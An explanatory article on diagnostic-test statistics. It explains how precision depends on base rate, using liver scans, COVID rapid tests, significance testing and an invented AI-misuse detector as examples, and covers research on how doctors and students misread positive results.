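# Base rates and predictive values: why a detector's precision depends on how common its target is

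## The four outcomes of a yes-or-no test and the rates built from them

A detector is any procedure that examines a case and gives a yes-or-no answer about whether it is the target. Examples include a blood test for an infection, a bank's fraud filter, and a program that scans network traffic for intruders. Statisticians describe how well a detector works with a few rates, all calculated from the same four counts. People often confuse these rates, partly because their names are similar and partly because different fields use the same name for different things.

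The confusion does the most damage when the target is rare, because a detector can be right about 99% of harmless cases and still be wrong in nine alarms out of ten. Suppose a company runs an invented detector (the "example detector" from here on) on one million conversations with its AI chat service, 1,000 of which involve misuse. The detector flags 90% of the misuse, which is 900 conversations. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which is 9,990. The company's reviewers receive 10,890 alarms, and only 900 of them, about 8%, are right. The detector is working normally, but harmless conversations are so numerous that even a small error rate on them produces far more alarms than the misuse does.

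The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* gives a similar example from real mammography screening. The test was negative for 96.8% of the women without cancer, yet 3,885 of the 4,514 positive results were false.

### The two-by-two table

The **positive class** is the set of cases that the detector is meant to find, such as fraudulent payments or ill patients. Every other case is negative. The detector either flags a case or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A **true positive** is a positive case that the detector flags, and a **false negative**, or miss, is a positive case that it does not flag. A **false positive** is a negative case that it flags, and a **true negative** is a negative case that it does not flag.

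Altman and Bland (1994) explained the rates in *Diagnostic tests 1*, a short note in the *British Medical Journal*, using data on 344 patients who had a liver scan. Doctors established the true state of each liver by biopsy, surgery or post-mortem examination.

| | Liver truly abnormal | Liver truly normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan abnormal (flagged) | 231 true positives | 32 false positives | 263 |
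| Scan normal (unflagged) | 27 false negatives | 54 true negatives | 81 |
| Total | 258 | 86 | 344 |

The columns show the true condition and the rows show the test result. Some authors swap the two, so it is worth checking the headings before copying a formula. Terms also vary. Altman and Bland use "true positives" for all 258 patients with an abnormal liver, but the term now refers only to the 231 whom the scan correctly identified.

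Sorting cases into the columns also requires knowing the truth about each one. In practice, investigators choose a reference standard, a procedure whose answer they agree to accept, and Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that some of the rates describe a test only relative to that standard. The standard itself can be unreliable. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, had five experts look for signs of tuberculosis in the same 1,256 chest X-rays, on the type of film that doctors usually took as the standard. One expert picked out 50 films and another picked out 100. A third read the films twice and, on the first reading, missed 22% of those he called positive on the second.

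### Rates read down the truth

The **base rate**, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of all cases that belong to the positive class. Here it is 258 of 344 patients, or 0.75. It is a property of the patients and does not depend on the scan.

**Sensitivity** is the share of positive cases (the left-hand column) that the detector flags, here 231 of 258. Machine-learning researchers call it recall, and security engineers often call it the detection rate. **Specificity** is the share of negative cases that the detector leaves unflagged, 54 of 86. The **false-positive rate** is the share of negative cases that it flags, 32 of 86, which equals one minus specificity.

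Each of these error measures is calculated from a single column. If the hospital had scanned three times as many patients with normal livers, all of the same kind as before, both the 32 and the 54 would have tripled and specificity would have stayed the same. For this reason the medical primer *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test. However, Feinstein (1975), in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, pointed out that the two rates still depend on the kind of patients in each group, even though they are unaffected by the size of the groups.

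The **likelihood ratio** is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For the liver scan it is 0.895 divided by 0.372, or 2.41, so an abnormal scan is about two and a half times as common among patients with abnormal livers as among patients with normal ones. An alarm multiplies the odds that the target is present by this ratio. Before the scan, the odds of an abnormal liver were 258 to 86, or 3 to 1. Among patients with an abnormal scan, they were 231 to 32, or about 7.2 to 1, which is 3 times 2.41.

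### Rates read along the verdict

A doctor reading a scan knows the patient's row in the table, which is the test result, but not the column, which is the true condition. Harrell (2017), in *Clinicians' Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities*, calls sensitivity and specificity backwards because they start from the unknown condition and give the probability of a result the doctor already has. Feinstein had made a similar complaint four decades earlier. Investigators evaluate a test on patients whose condition they have confirmed, but clinicians use it to help find out whether a patient has the condition.

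**Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, 231 of 263. Medical authors call it the positive predictive value, or PPV. The **false discovery rate** is the share of flagged cases that are truly negative, 32 of 263, and equals one minus precision. The **negative predictive value**, or NPV, is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative, 54 of 81, or 0.67, although the online text of Altman and Bland's follow-up note gives 0.59.

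Every row draws on both columns, so these rates change with the base rate. In that follow-up, *Diagnostic tests 2* (1994), Altman and Bland applied the same scan to an imagined clinic where only a quarter of the patients have an abnormal liver. The PPV falls from 0.88 to 0.45 and the NPV rises to 0.95. Dividing the left-hand column of the table by three and multiplying the right-hand column by three keeps the total at 344 patients and gives 77 true positives, 9 misses, 96 false positives and 162 true negatives. Sensitivity is still 77 of 86 and specificity still 162 of 258, but only 77 of the 173 abnormal scans are now correct, which is the PPV of 0.45. A short formula does the same calculation for any base rate.

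Feinstein gave the extreme example of a test no better than a coin toss, which flags half of the ill and half of the healthy. Among 100 ill people and 10 healthy ones, 91% of its positive results will be correct, but among 10 ill people and 100 healthy ones, only 9% will be. High precision therefore means little unless we know what proportion of the people tested were ill.

The next table sets the liver scan beside the example detector, with misuse in one conversation per thousand.

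| Rate | What it counts | Divided by | Liver scan | Example detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | positive cases | all cases | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | true positives | all positive cases | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | true negatives | all negative cases | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| False-positive rate | false positives | all negative cases | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Precision (PPV) | true positives | all flagged cases | 0.88 | 0.08 |
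| False discovery rate | false positives | all flagged cases | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| NPV | true negatives | all unflagged cases | 0.67 | 0.9999 |
| Accuracy | true positives and true negatives | all cases | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The example detector matches the scan's sensitivity and has much higher specificity, yet only 8% of its alarms are correct, compared with 88% for the scan, because its target has a lower base rate. Judging an alarm by the detector's error rates without considering the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy.

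A detector with low precision can still be useful. Demortier (2016), in *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix*, sets a minimum condition: precision must exceed the base rate, since otherwise a flagged case is no more likely to be positive than a case drawn at random. This condition holds exactly when sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate. The example detector easily meets it, because a flagged conversation is about 83 times as likely to involve misuse as an average one. Demortier also shows that only three of these quantities are independent, so the base rate, sensitivity and specificity determine the others.

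### False-positive rate, false discovery rate and "false alarm rate"

The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of negative cases. The false discovery rate divides the same number by the number of flagged cases. The two rates are 37% and 12% for the liver scan, and 1% and 92% for the example detector. A buyer who confused the detector's two rates would greatly misjudge the reviewers' workload.

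Published authors regularly mix them up. Writing about COVID tests, the statistics blog StatsChat (2020) listed three possible meanings of "false positive rate": false positives as a share of uninfected people, of positive results, or of all tests. It found the first two in common use. Feinstein's own article uses the second. His illustrative test wrongly flags 10 of 100 healthy patients and correctly flags 45 ill ones, and he gives its "false positive rate" as 18%, which is 10 out of 55 positive results. Most authors today would say 10%. Stovitz, Thompson and Demmer (2021) raised the matter in *Letters to the Editor* in response to a report on COVID antibody tests, and the researchers behind the report agreed that the term commonly means one minus specificity.

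"False alarm rate" is used even more loosely. Engineers often use it for the false-positive rate, but weather forecasters have used it for the false discovery rate. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the national false alarm rate for United States tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that no tornado followed about three warnings in four. The false-positive rate would be far smaller, because its denominator would be all the occasions without a tornado, which vastly outnumber the warnings. Their 2009 correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, replaced "rate" with "ratio" and acknowledged that the headings in their two-by-two table had been transposed. They had surveyed 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used either term and found that 10 departed from the accepted definitions. They advised authors to state how they calculate their figures.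 A reader of a vendor's brochure can likewise ask what the number of false alarms was divided by.

### Accuracy

Strictly, **accuracy** is the share of all cases, positive and negative, that the detector classifies correctly. Used loosely, the word can mean almost any of the rates above. Feinstein, for example, calls precision "positive accuracy". A claim that a product is "99% accurate" is therefore hard to interpret until the seller says which cases are in the denominator.

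The strict version of accuracy also has a defect, because it depends on the base rate. Eisenberg (1995), in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, explains that accuracy moves between sensitivity and specificity as the base rate changes, and is halfway between them when half the patients are ill. The liver scan has an accuracy of 0.83 in the original study. In the clinic where a quarter of the livers are abnormal, its accuracy drops to 0.69, and a doctor who skipped the scan and declared every patient healthy would do better, with 0.75. The same problem occurs when the target is rare. A program that never raised an alarm would catch no misuse, but it would classify 99.9% of the million conversations correctly, compared with 99.0% for the example detector.

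### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors compute a score, such as an estimated probability of fraud, and raise an alarm when it passes a chosen **threshold**. The four counts in the table are for a single threshold, and moving it changes all of them. Demortier illustrates this with two bell-shaped distributions of scores, one for negative cases centred on 0.25 and one for positive cases centred on 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 84% each. Raising it to 0.75 increases specificity to 98% but cuts sensitivity to 50%. If half the cases are positive, precision rises from 84% to 96%. A higher threshold usually raises precision, but if a few negative cases have the very highest scores, most of the alarms that remain at a strict threshold can be false. Human judges have thresholds too, and the X-ray reader who marked 100 films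 may simply have wanted less evidence than the reader who marked 50.

### Where the terms come from

Binney's *On the Origin of Sensitivity and Specificity* (2021) traces both ideas to blood tests for syphilis in the early 1900s. Feinstein and many later authors credited Yerushalmy's 1947 paper with introducing them, but Yerushalmy described measuring the two as "the usual procedure". Vecchio wrote about the predictive value of a single test in 1966, and Feinstein cites Vecchio's tables to show how widely the share of false results varies when doctors use the same test in populations with different prevalence.

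## How to calculate precision from the base rate

A company that knows its detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and has some idea of the base rate, can work out the precision before the detector raises any alarms. The method extends the count from the opening example, which gave 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, to any number of cases.

Suppose the detector examines N cases. The positive cases number N × base rate, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The negative cases number N × (1 − base rate), and it flags a share of them equal to its false-positive rate. When we divide the true alarms by all alarms to get precision, N cancels:

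precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For the example detector with misuse in one conversation per thousand, this gives 0.0009 / 0.01089, or 8.3%, in line with the earlier count.

Counting the unflagged cases in the same way gives the negative predictive value:

NPV = (specificity × (1 − base rate)) / (specificity × (1 − base rate) + (1 − sensitivity) × base rate)

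### Bayes' theorem and the odds form

The precision formula is an instance of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given a positive case (the sensitivity) into the probability of a positive case given an alarm (the precision). To derive it, write the probability that a case is both positive and flagged in two ways. It equals the base rate times the sensitivity, and it also equals the probability of an alarm times the precision. Setting the two products equal and dividing by the probability of an alarm gives

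P(positive | alarm) = P(alarm | positive) × P(positive) / P(alarm)

where the vertical bar means "given". An alarm can come from a positive or a negative case, so P(alarm) is the sum that the precision formula divides by.

Altman and Bland call the base rate the prior probability, meaning the probability before the test, and the predictive value the posterior probability, meaning the revised probability after it. Colquhoun (2014) points out in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* that every term in the calculation can be a long-run frequency that someone could in principle count. The calculation therefore doesn't have to involve anyone's opinion, although the words "prior" and "posterior" may suggest that it does.

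The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a base rate of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. If we write Bayes' theorem once for the positive class and once for the negative class, and divide the first equation by the second, P(alarm) cancels:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

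The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 90 for the example detector. An alarm turns odds of 1 to 999 into 90 to 999, which is a probability of 90 / (90 + 999), again 8.3%. Without an alarm, the multiplier is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, about 0.1 here, so the odds of misuse fall roughly tenfold.

The odds form separates the detector's contribution from the population's. Varoquaux suggests the likelihood ratio as a measure for this reason in lecture slides on evaluating classifiers. A buyer can combine a vendor's likelihood ratio with the base rate in their own traffic, provided the detector's two error rates stay the same there.

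An alarm can be more likely wrong than right even when its likelihood ratio is large. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, describes a hypothetical court case where the evidence is 250 times more probable if the suspect is guilty than if innocent. The odds of guilt before the evidence were 1 to 1,000. Multiplying them by 250 gives odds of 250 to 1,000, or four to one against guilt.

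### The example detector at four base rates

The next table runs the example detector on one million conversations at four base rates, with its error rates unchanged.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Missed misuse | NPV | Harmless share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 10,000 | 98.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 1,000 | 99.90% | 99% |
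| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 100 | 99.990% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 | 99.9990% | 99.99% |

True alarms fall tenfold from each row to the next, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because most conversations are harmless in all four rows. When the target is rare, precision is roughly the likelihood ratio times the base rate. At a base rate of 0.01%, this approximation gives 90 × 0.0001, or 0.9%, which matches the exact figure.

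NPV is high in every row and rises as the target gets rarer, but the last column shows that the detector contributes little to this. At a base rate of 0.1%, a conversation picked at random is harmless with probability 99.9%. A detector that caught only half the misuse, with the same specificity, would still have an NPV of 99.95%. When a vendor advertises a high NPV for a rare target, the figure mostly reflects how rare the target is. The number of missed cases, or the sensitivity, is much more informative. In the 0.1% row, the detector misses 100 of the 1,000 misuse conversations.

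### Three working rules

*When are half the alarms right?* True and false alarms are equal in number when the odds before the alarm are 1 to the likelihood ratio. In terms of the base rate, this break-even point is

false-positive rate / (sensitivity + false-positive rate)

For the example detector, the break-even base rate is 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. If fewer than one conversation in 91 involves misuse, most alarms will be false. The textbook chapter *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value* (2023) plots PPV against prevalence for a test with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity. That test misses far fewer cases than the example detector, but its likelihood ratio is only 9.9, so its break-even base rate is about 9%.

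*How low must the false-positive rate be?* Solving the precision formula for the false-positive rate gives

false-positive rate = sensitivity × odds before the alarm × (1 − target precision) / target precision

Suppose the company wants half of its alarms to be right at a base rate of 0.1%. The last factor is then 1, so the false-positive rate must be 0.90 × 1/999, or about 0.09%, which is about one-eleventh of the detector's present 1%. If the company wants nine alarms in ten to be right, the rate must be about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 harmless conversations. So for any rare target, most alarms will be false unless the false-positive rate is below the base rate.

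When the target is rare, lowering the false-positive rate can improve precision much more than raising sensitivity. Raising the example detector's sensitivity from 90% to 100% multiplies its likelihood ratio by only 1.11. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would then raise 1,000 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, and precision would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten. The detector would then raise 900 true alarms and 999 false ones, for a precision of 47%. Even if this stricter detector caught only half as much misuse as before, 450 of its 1,449 alarms would be correct, for a precision of 31%. Whether that trade is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each cause. If half of all conversations involved misuse, precision would already be 98.9%, and the same tenfold cut would add only one percentage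 point.

### A check on the rapid tests of 2020

In November 2020, when Germany was deciding whom to test with rapid COVID tests, the Robert Koch Institute, its federal public health institute, published *Testergebnisse richtig einordnen* ("Interpreting test results correctly"; Lein, Leuker and colleagues, 2020). It compared mass testing with testing people who had symptoms, using a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% for both. Manufacturers were reporting sensitivities of 90% to 98%, but had measured them on samples already positive in a laboratory PCR test. Only about 80% of samples from infected people contain the virus, partly because of bad swabs, so the institute took 80% as the most that the test could achieve in practice.

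In mass testing, where prevalence is 0.05%, 5 people in 10,000 are infected. The test finds 4 of them and wrongly flags about 200 of the other 9,995, so the PPV is 4/204. The German article gives this as 1.9%, and *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) rounds it to 2.0%. Among people with symptoms, where prevalence is 10%, the test finds 800 of 1,000 infected people and wrongly flags 180 of 9,000 others, for a PPV of 81.6%. Calculating with odds gives the same results. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.02, or 40, which turns odds of 1 to 1,999 into 40 to 1,999 (2.0%) and odds of 1 to 9 into 40 to 9 (81.6%).

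The NPV is 99.99% for mass testing and 97.8% for people with symptoms. It is lower for people with symptoms even though a negative result reduced their chance of infection by more percentage points, from 10% to 2.2%, compared with 0.05% to 0.01% in mass testing.

The 2% figure is close to a worst case. Lein and colleagues put the prevalence in the general population between 0.05% and 5%, depending on the state of the outbreak, and at 5% the formula gives a PPV of 68%. The break-even prevalence, 2.4%, lies inside that range. A higher specificity also raises the PPV. A review they cite found specificities from 98.8% to 99.9%, and at 99.9% the low-prevalence group would have only about 10 false positives and a PPV of 29%.

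### Significance tests as detectors

The same arithmetic applies to hypothesis testing. A significance test's alarm is a significant result, which occurs when the p-value falls below a cutoff, usually 0.05. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, so the cutoff is the test's false-positive rate. The test's sensitivity is called its **power**, the probability of a significant result when the effect is real. The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true.

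Colquhoun imagines 1,000 experiments on candidate drugs, 100 of which work. With a power of 0.8, the tests detect 80 of these. They also give significant results for 45 (5%) of the 900 useless drugs. Of the 125 "discoveries", 45 are false, or 36%. Many researchers would have expected 5%, confusing the false-positive rate with the false discovery rate. If the studies are too small and power drops to 0.2, the tests make only 20 true discoveries alongside the 45 false ones, so 69% of the discoveries are false.

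*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the odds form to research findings in general. R is the odds, before the study, that a tested relationship is real. A significant finding is more likely true than false when power × R exceeds the significance cutoff, which is the break-even rule again. With a power of 0.8 and a cutoff of 0.05, R must exceed 1 to 16. A search for schizophrenia genes falls far short of that if only ten of 100,000 gene variants matter, because R is then about 1 to 10,000. With 60% power, the study would find six of the ten along with about 5,000 false ones, so each finding would have about a 0.12% chance of being real. Repeating the study works like a second alarm, and *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that replication raises the PPV.

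Ioannidis adds a term for bias to this formula: u, the share of otherwise negative analyses that are published as positive findings because of selective reporting or flexible analysis. Bias raises the effective false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.95u. It also raises the effective power, but by less. The table gives six of his scenarios, and the last column applies the same formula with u set to zero.

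| Type of study | Power | Odds before the study | Bias (u) | PPV | PPV without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run randomised trial | 0.80 | 1 to 1 | 0.10 | 85% | 94% |
| Pooled analysis of small, inconclusive studies | 0.80 | 1 to 3 | 0.40 | 41% | 84% |
| Exploratory epidemiology, large sample | 0.80 | 1 to 10 | 0.30 | 20% | 62% |
| Early-phase trial, small sample | 0.20 | 1 to 5 | 0.20 | 23% | 44% |
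| Exploratory epidemiology, small sample | 0.20 | 1 to 10 | 0.30 | 12% | 29% |
| Mass search with few true targets | 0.20 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.15% | 0.4% |

Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's "proof" is partly circular. He counts every significant result as merely p ≤ 0.05, even when the actual p-value was 0.001, and his bias term then removes most of the remaining evidence. As a result, the only designs whose findings end up more than 50% likely to be true are those that started at 50% or more. The algebra supports Goodman and Greenland on this point. With bias u, even a study with full power and no chance errors has a likelihood ratio of only 1/u, so at 10% bias, which Ioannidis treats as low, no single finding can multiply the odds by more than ten.

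Ioannidis (2007) replied that, even without bias, the PPV is probably below 50% for most research that is neither randomised nor large. In the last column of the table, the PPV stays below 50% for the small studies but rises to 62% for the large exploratory one. He also accepted that the ceiling is a feature of the model, in which a finding cannot become more likely true than false until bias falls below the pre-study odds. The dispute is then about how much bias there is, and Ioannidis argued that his estimates fit the rates at which later studies refute earlier ones better than estimates without bias do.

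Other critics objected that the model divides hypotheses into true and false, when real effects come in all sizes. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated 5,000 published findings per scenario with effects of varying size, and counted an effect as true if it exceeded the smallest size that would matter. When effects followed a single bell curve around zero, PPV fell from 85% to 76% for the randomised trial and from 20% to 17% for the large exploratory study. The true-or-false division therefore does not explain why the 2005 results were so bleak. However, the simulations keep Ioannidis's assumptions about bias and base rates, so they do not test whether those were right.

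### What share of hypotheses is true?

Colquhoun's 36% assumes that there is no bias and that one hypothesis in ten is true. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, called that figure "wholly unrealistic". They pointed out that if 55% of hypotheses are true, only about 5% of discoveries are false. Eleven senior colleagues in their physiology department guessed that experiments had supported their own hypotheses 70% of the time on average, and 22 of 25 recent papers reported support for the hypothesis being tested.

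Neither survey measures the base rate, because both count significant results, whose reliability is in dispute, as Loiselle and Ramchandra partly acknowledge. At a power of 0.8, only about 20 of 25 tests would give significant results even if every hypothesis were true, so a count of 22 may partly reflect which results journals publish. Loiselle and Ramchandra are still right that nobody knows the base rate and that the share of significant results that are false changes greatly with it. Colquhoun agreed in his *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra* (2015) that 0.1 was only a first example, too low for some fields and too high for others.

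He based his argument instead on results that only just reach significance. In simulations of 100,000 experiments with a real effect and 100,000 without, 1,424 of the first group and 511 of the second gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.05. Such results are therefore only 2.8 times as common when the effect is real, compared with 16 times for significant results as a whole. If half of all hypotheses are true, 26% of these borderline discoveries are false, and if a tenth are true, 76% are. Similarly, when a detector computes a score, an alarm that barely passes the threshold is usually weaker evidence than the detector's overall precision suggests.

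The exact percentages depend on modelling choices, including the assumption that a false hypothesis means an effect of exactly zero. In *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'* (2019), Colquhoun conceded that there are endless ways to calculate this risk and that his choice was arbitrary, though he still considered it reasonable.

### The false discovery rate of Benjamini and Hochberg

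Statisticians usually associate the term "false discovery rate" with *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995), which defines it without using a base rate. The definition applies to a family of tests, such as tests of 15 outcomes in one medical trial. The rate is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries in the family, and that share counts as zero if there are no discoveries.

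The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen limit q. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with q × rank / m. The largest p-value that is no higher than its limit becomes the cutoff, and every result up to it counts as a discovery. Benjamini and Hochberg applied this to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The five smallest of its 15 p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. With q at 0.05, the limit for the fourth, which was for a reduction in deaths, is 0.05 × 4/15, or 0.013, so it passes. The fifth exceeds its limit of 0.017, and all the later ones exceed theirs, so the first four results count as discoveries. The older Bonferroni correction, which guards against even one false discovery among the 15 tests, sets a single cutoff of 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and would have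 excluded the reduction in deaths.

The procedure doesn't need a base rate because the number of discoveries provides similar information. Testing m hypotheses at a cutoff of a produces at most about a × m false discoveries. Dividing that by the total number of discoveries gives an upper estimate of the share that are false. With a 1% false-positive rate, the example detector raises at most 10,000 false alarms on one million conversations. It raises 10,890 alarms in total, so no more than about 92% should be false, and the true share is just under that.

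Unlike Colquhoun's calculation, the guarantee is an average over families of tests, including those without discoveries. If none of the hypotheses in a family is true, every discovery is false, but the guarantee still holds because at least 95% of such families produce no discovery. For a single test, the procedure reduces to the ordinary rule p ≤ 0.05, which does not give the probability that a significant result is wrong. Colquhoun regretted borrowing the term. In 2015 he suggested "false-positive rate" instead, although that is the usual name for one minus specificity, and in 2017 he settled on "false positive risk".

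With thousands of tests, the two quantities are close. The textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* shows that the procedure in effect uses the data to estimate the Bayesian probability that a case beyond the cutoff is a false discovery. In its example, a prostate study of 6,033 genes with a limit of 10%, the procedure selects 28 genes, compared with 9 under a stricter rule that limits the chance of any false discovery. The original proof assumes that the tests without a real effect are independent, which the chapter describes as usually unrealistic. A detector's alarms can also violate this assumption, for instance when it wrongly flags a harmless phrase that appears in thousands of conversations on the same day.

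## The base-rate fallacy: how people misread a positive result

Calculating precision takes two multiplications, an addition and a division, but most people who face a positive result guess instead, usually far too high. Psychologists have studied these guesses since the 1970s, mostly with students and doctors. Their experiments show where the guesses come from and how rewording the problem can improve them.

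### Two errors

The base-rate fallacy covers two mistakes. The **inverse fallacy** is mistaking a detector's sensitivity for its precision. A reviewer making this mistake reads that the example detector flags 90% of misuse and concludes that a flagged conversation has a 90% chance of being misuse. **Base-rate neglect** is giving too little weight to how rare the target is. A reviewer might understand the detector's error rates but reason as if misuse and harmless conversations were equally common, and so put the chance that a flagged conversation is misuse at 98.9% instead of the correct 8.3%.

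Hefter and colleagues describe the two errors as intertwined, since anyone who mistakes sensitivity for precision has also left out the base rate. But someone who commits the inverse fallacy has to learn which group sensitivity is a proportion of, while someone who neglects the base rate may only need a reminder of it. Experimenters can often tell the errors apart by choosing numbers for which the two errors lead to different answers.

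### Engineers, lawyers and Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, studied base-rate neglect using problems that had no test sensitivity for people to misread. They told 85 volunteers that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

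The experiment didn't depend on how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering, which nobody can say exactly. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, each group should multiply its starting odds by the same likelihood ratio. The starting odds were 3 to 7 in one group and 7 to 3 in the other, so the final odds should differ by a factor of 5.4 whatever the description. Someone who would answer 50% with 30 engineers in the pool should answer about 84% with 70. Participants' answers averaged 50% with 30 engineers and 55% with 70.

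The volunteers did know how to use a base rate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man without describing him, the typical answers were 30% and 70%, which were correct. The experimenters also described "Dick", a capable, motivated man whose colleagues liked him, and deliberately gave no hint of his profession. Although this description was useless as evidence, it led the volunteers to disregard the base rate, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

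In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, mechanical young man with a taste for science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The rankings almost exactly matched those of a third group, who judged only how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each field (the correlation was 0.97). Kahneman and Tversky called judging probability by resemblance the representativeness heuristic. The graduate students relied on the sketch even though they expected predictions from the kind of personality tests behind it to be right only 23% of the time.

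### Doctors and screening tests

*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reprints a problem that Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave to a group of medically trained people in 1978. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if nothing is known about their symptoms? Among 1,000 people there will be about 50 false positives and at most one true positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of the respondents gave that answer, and 45% said 95%.

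Arjun Manrai and colleagues at Harvard Medical School repeated the question word for word in 2014. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 of their 61 respondents were right, including 6 of the 25 attending physicians and 2 of the 10 medical students. *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math* (Greenspun, 2015) reports that 27 of the 61 gave 95% as their answer. That is 44% of respondents, almost the same share as in 1978.

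However, the question is flawed because it never gives the test's sensitivity. The 95% therefore cannot come from confusing sensitivity with precision. It is one minus the false-positive rate. A respondent who thought "false-positive rate" meant the share of positive results that are false, as Feinstein had used the term three years earlier, would correctly reason that the answer was 95%. That reading was probably not rare. In *When Doctors Meet Numbers*, Berwick, Fineberg and Weinstein gave a questionnaire to 281 physicians and medical students and found frequent disagreement about what the term meant. Some of the respondents who failed the Casscells problem may therefore have done so because they understood the term differently.

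Eddy's 1982 mammography problem avoids the ambiguity by stating each rate. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) gives a version in which 1% of 40-year-old women at a routine screening have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance, so the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram is 7.8%. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated it at between 70% and 80%.

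Those answers suggest that the physicians committed the inverse fallacy: they confused the probability of cancer given a positive mammogram with the probability of a positive mammogram given cancer. Eddy also came to this conclusion. Their estimates were at or just below the sensitivity of 80%. If they had understood both rates and ignored only the base rate, they would have compared 80% with the false-positive rate of 9.6% and arrived at 89%.

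Later studies of health professionals gave similar results. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies published up to 2013. In the 13 that reported it, the share of participants who correctly estimated the probability of disease after a test ranged from 0% to 61%. Most errors after a positive result were overestimates. Many participants knew the relevant definitions. Between 76% and 88% of doctors, for example, could pick out the correct definition of sensitivity. Negative results also confused people. In one study, 56% of participants thought disease was more likely after a negative result than before it.

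Hefter and colleagues, in their November 2026 article, asked whether people are also confident in their wrong answers. They gave 30 physicians and 56 psychology and medical students eight screening problems, with all rates in percentages. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of the 86 participants were wrong, as were 57% to 93% of the physicians. The hardest problem was about a coronavirus PCR test, and 80 participants got it wrong. The last four problems offered four answer choices each, and 65% to 84% of participants got them wrong, which is not much better than the 75% expected from blind guessing.

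After each problem, participants rated their certainty from 0 to 4. Hefter and colleagues counted the rating as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, then averaged over the problems. The average was −0.55 for physicians and −0.83 for students, which was not a statistically significant difference. About seven in ten people in each group scored below zero, meaning they expressed more total certainty in their wrong answers than in their right ones. This is partly because they gave so many wrong answers, and Hefter and colleagues caution that a negative score doesn't show that most errors were confident ones. Specialists and senior physicians scored better than residents (−0.15 against −1.24), but one group had only 19 people and the other 11.

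### The same problem in natural frequencies

Here is Eddy's problem again, in the form that Hoffrage and colleagues recommend. Of 1,000 women screened at age 40, 10 have breast cancer. Eight of these 10 get a positive mammogram, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. How many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer? The reader adds 8 and 95 to get 103 positive mammograms and answers 8 out of 103, which is 7.8%.

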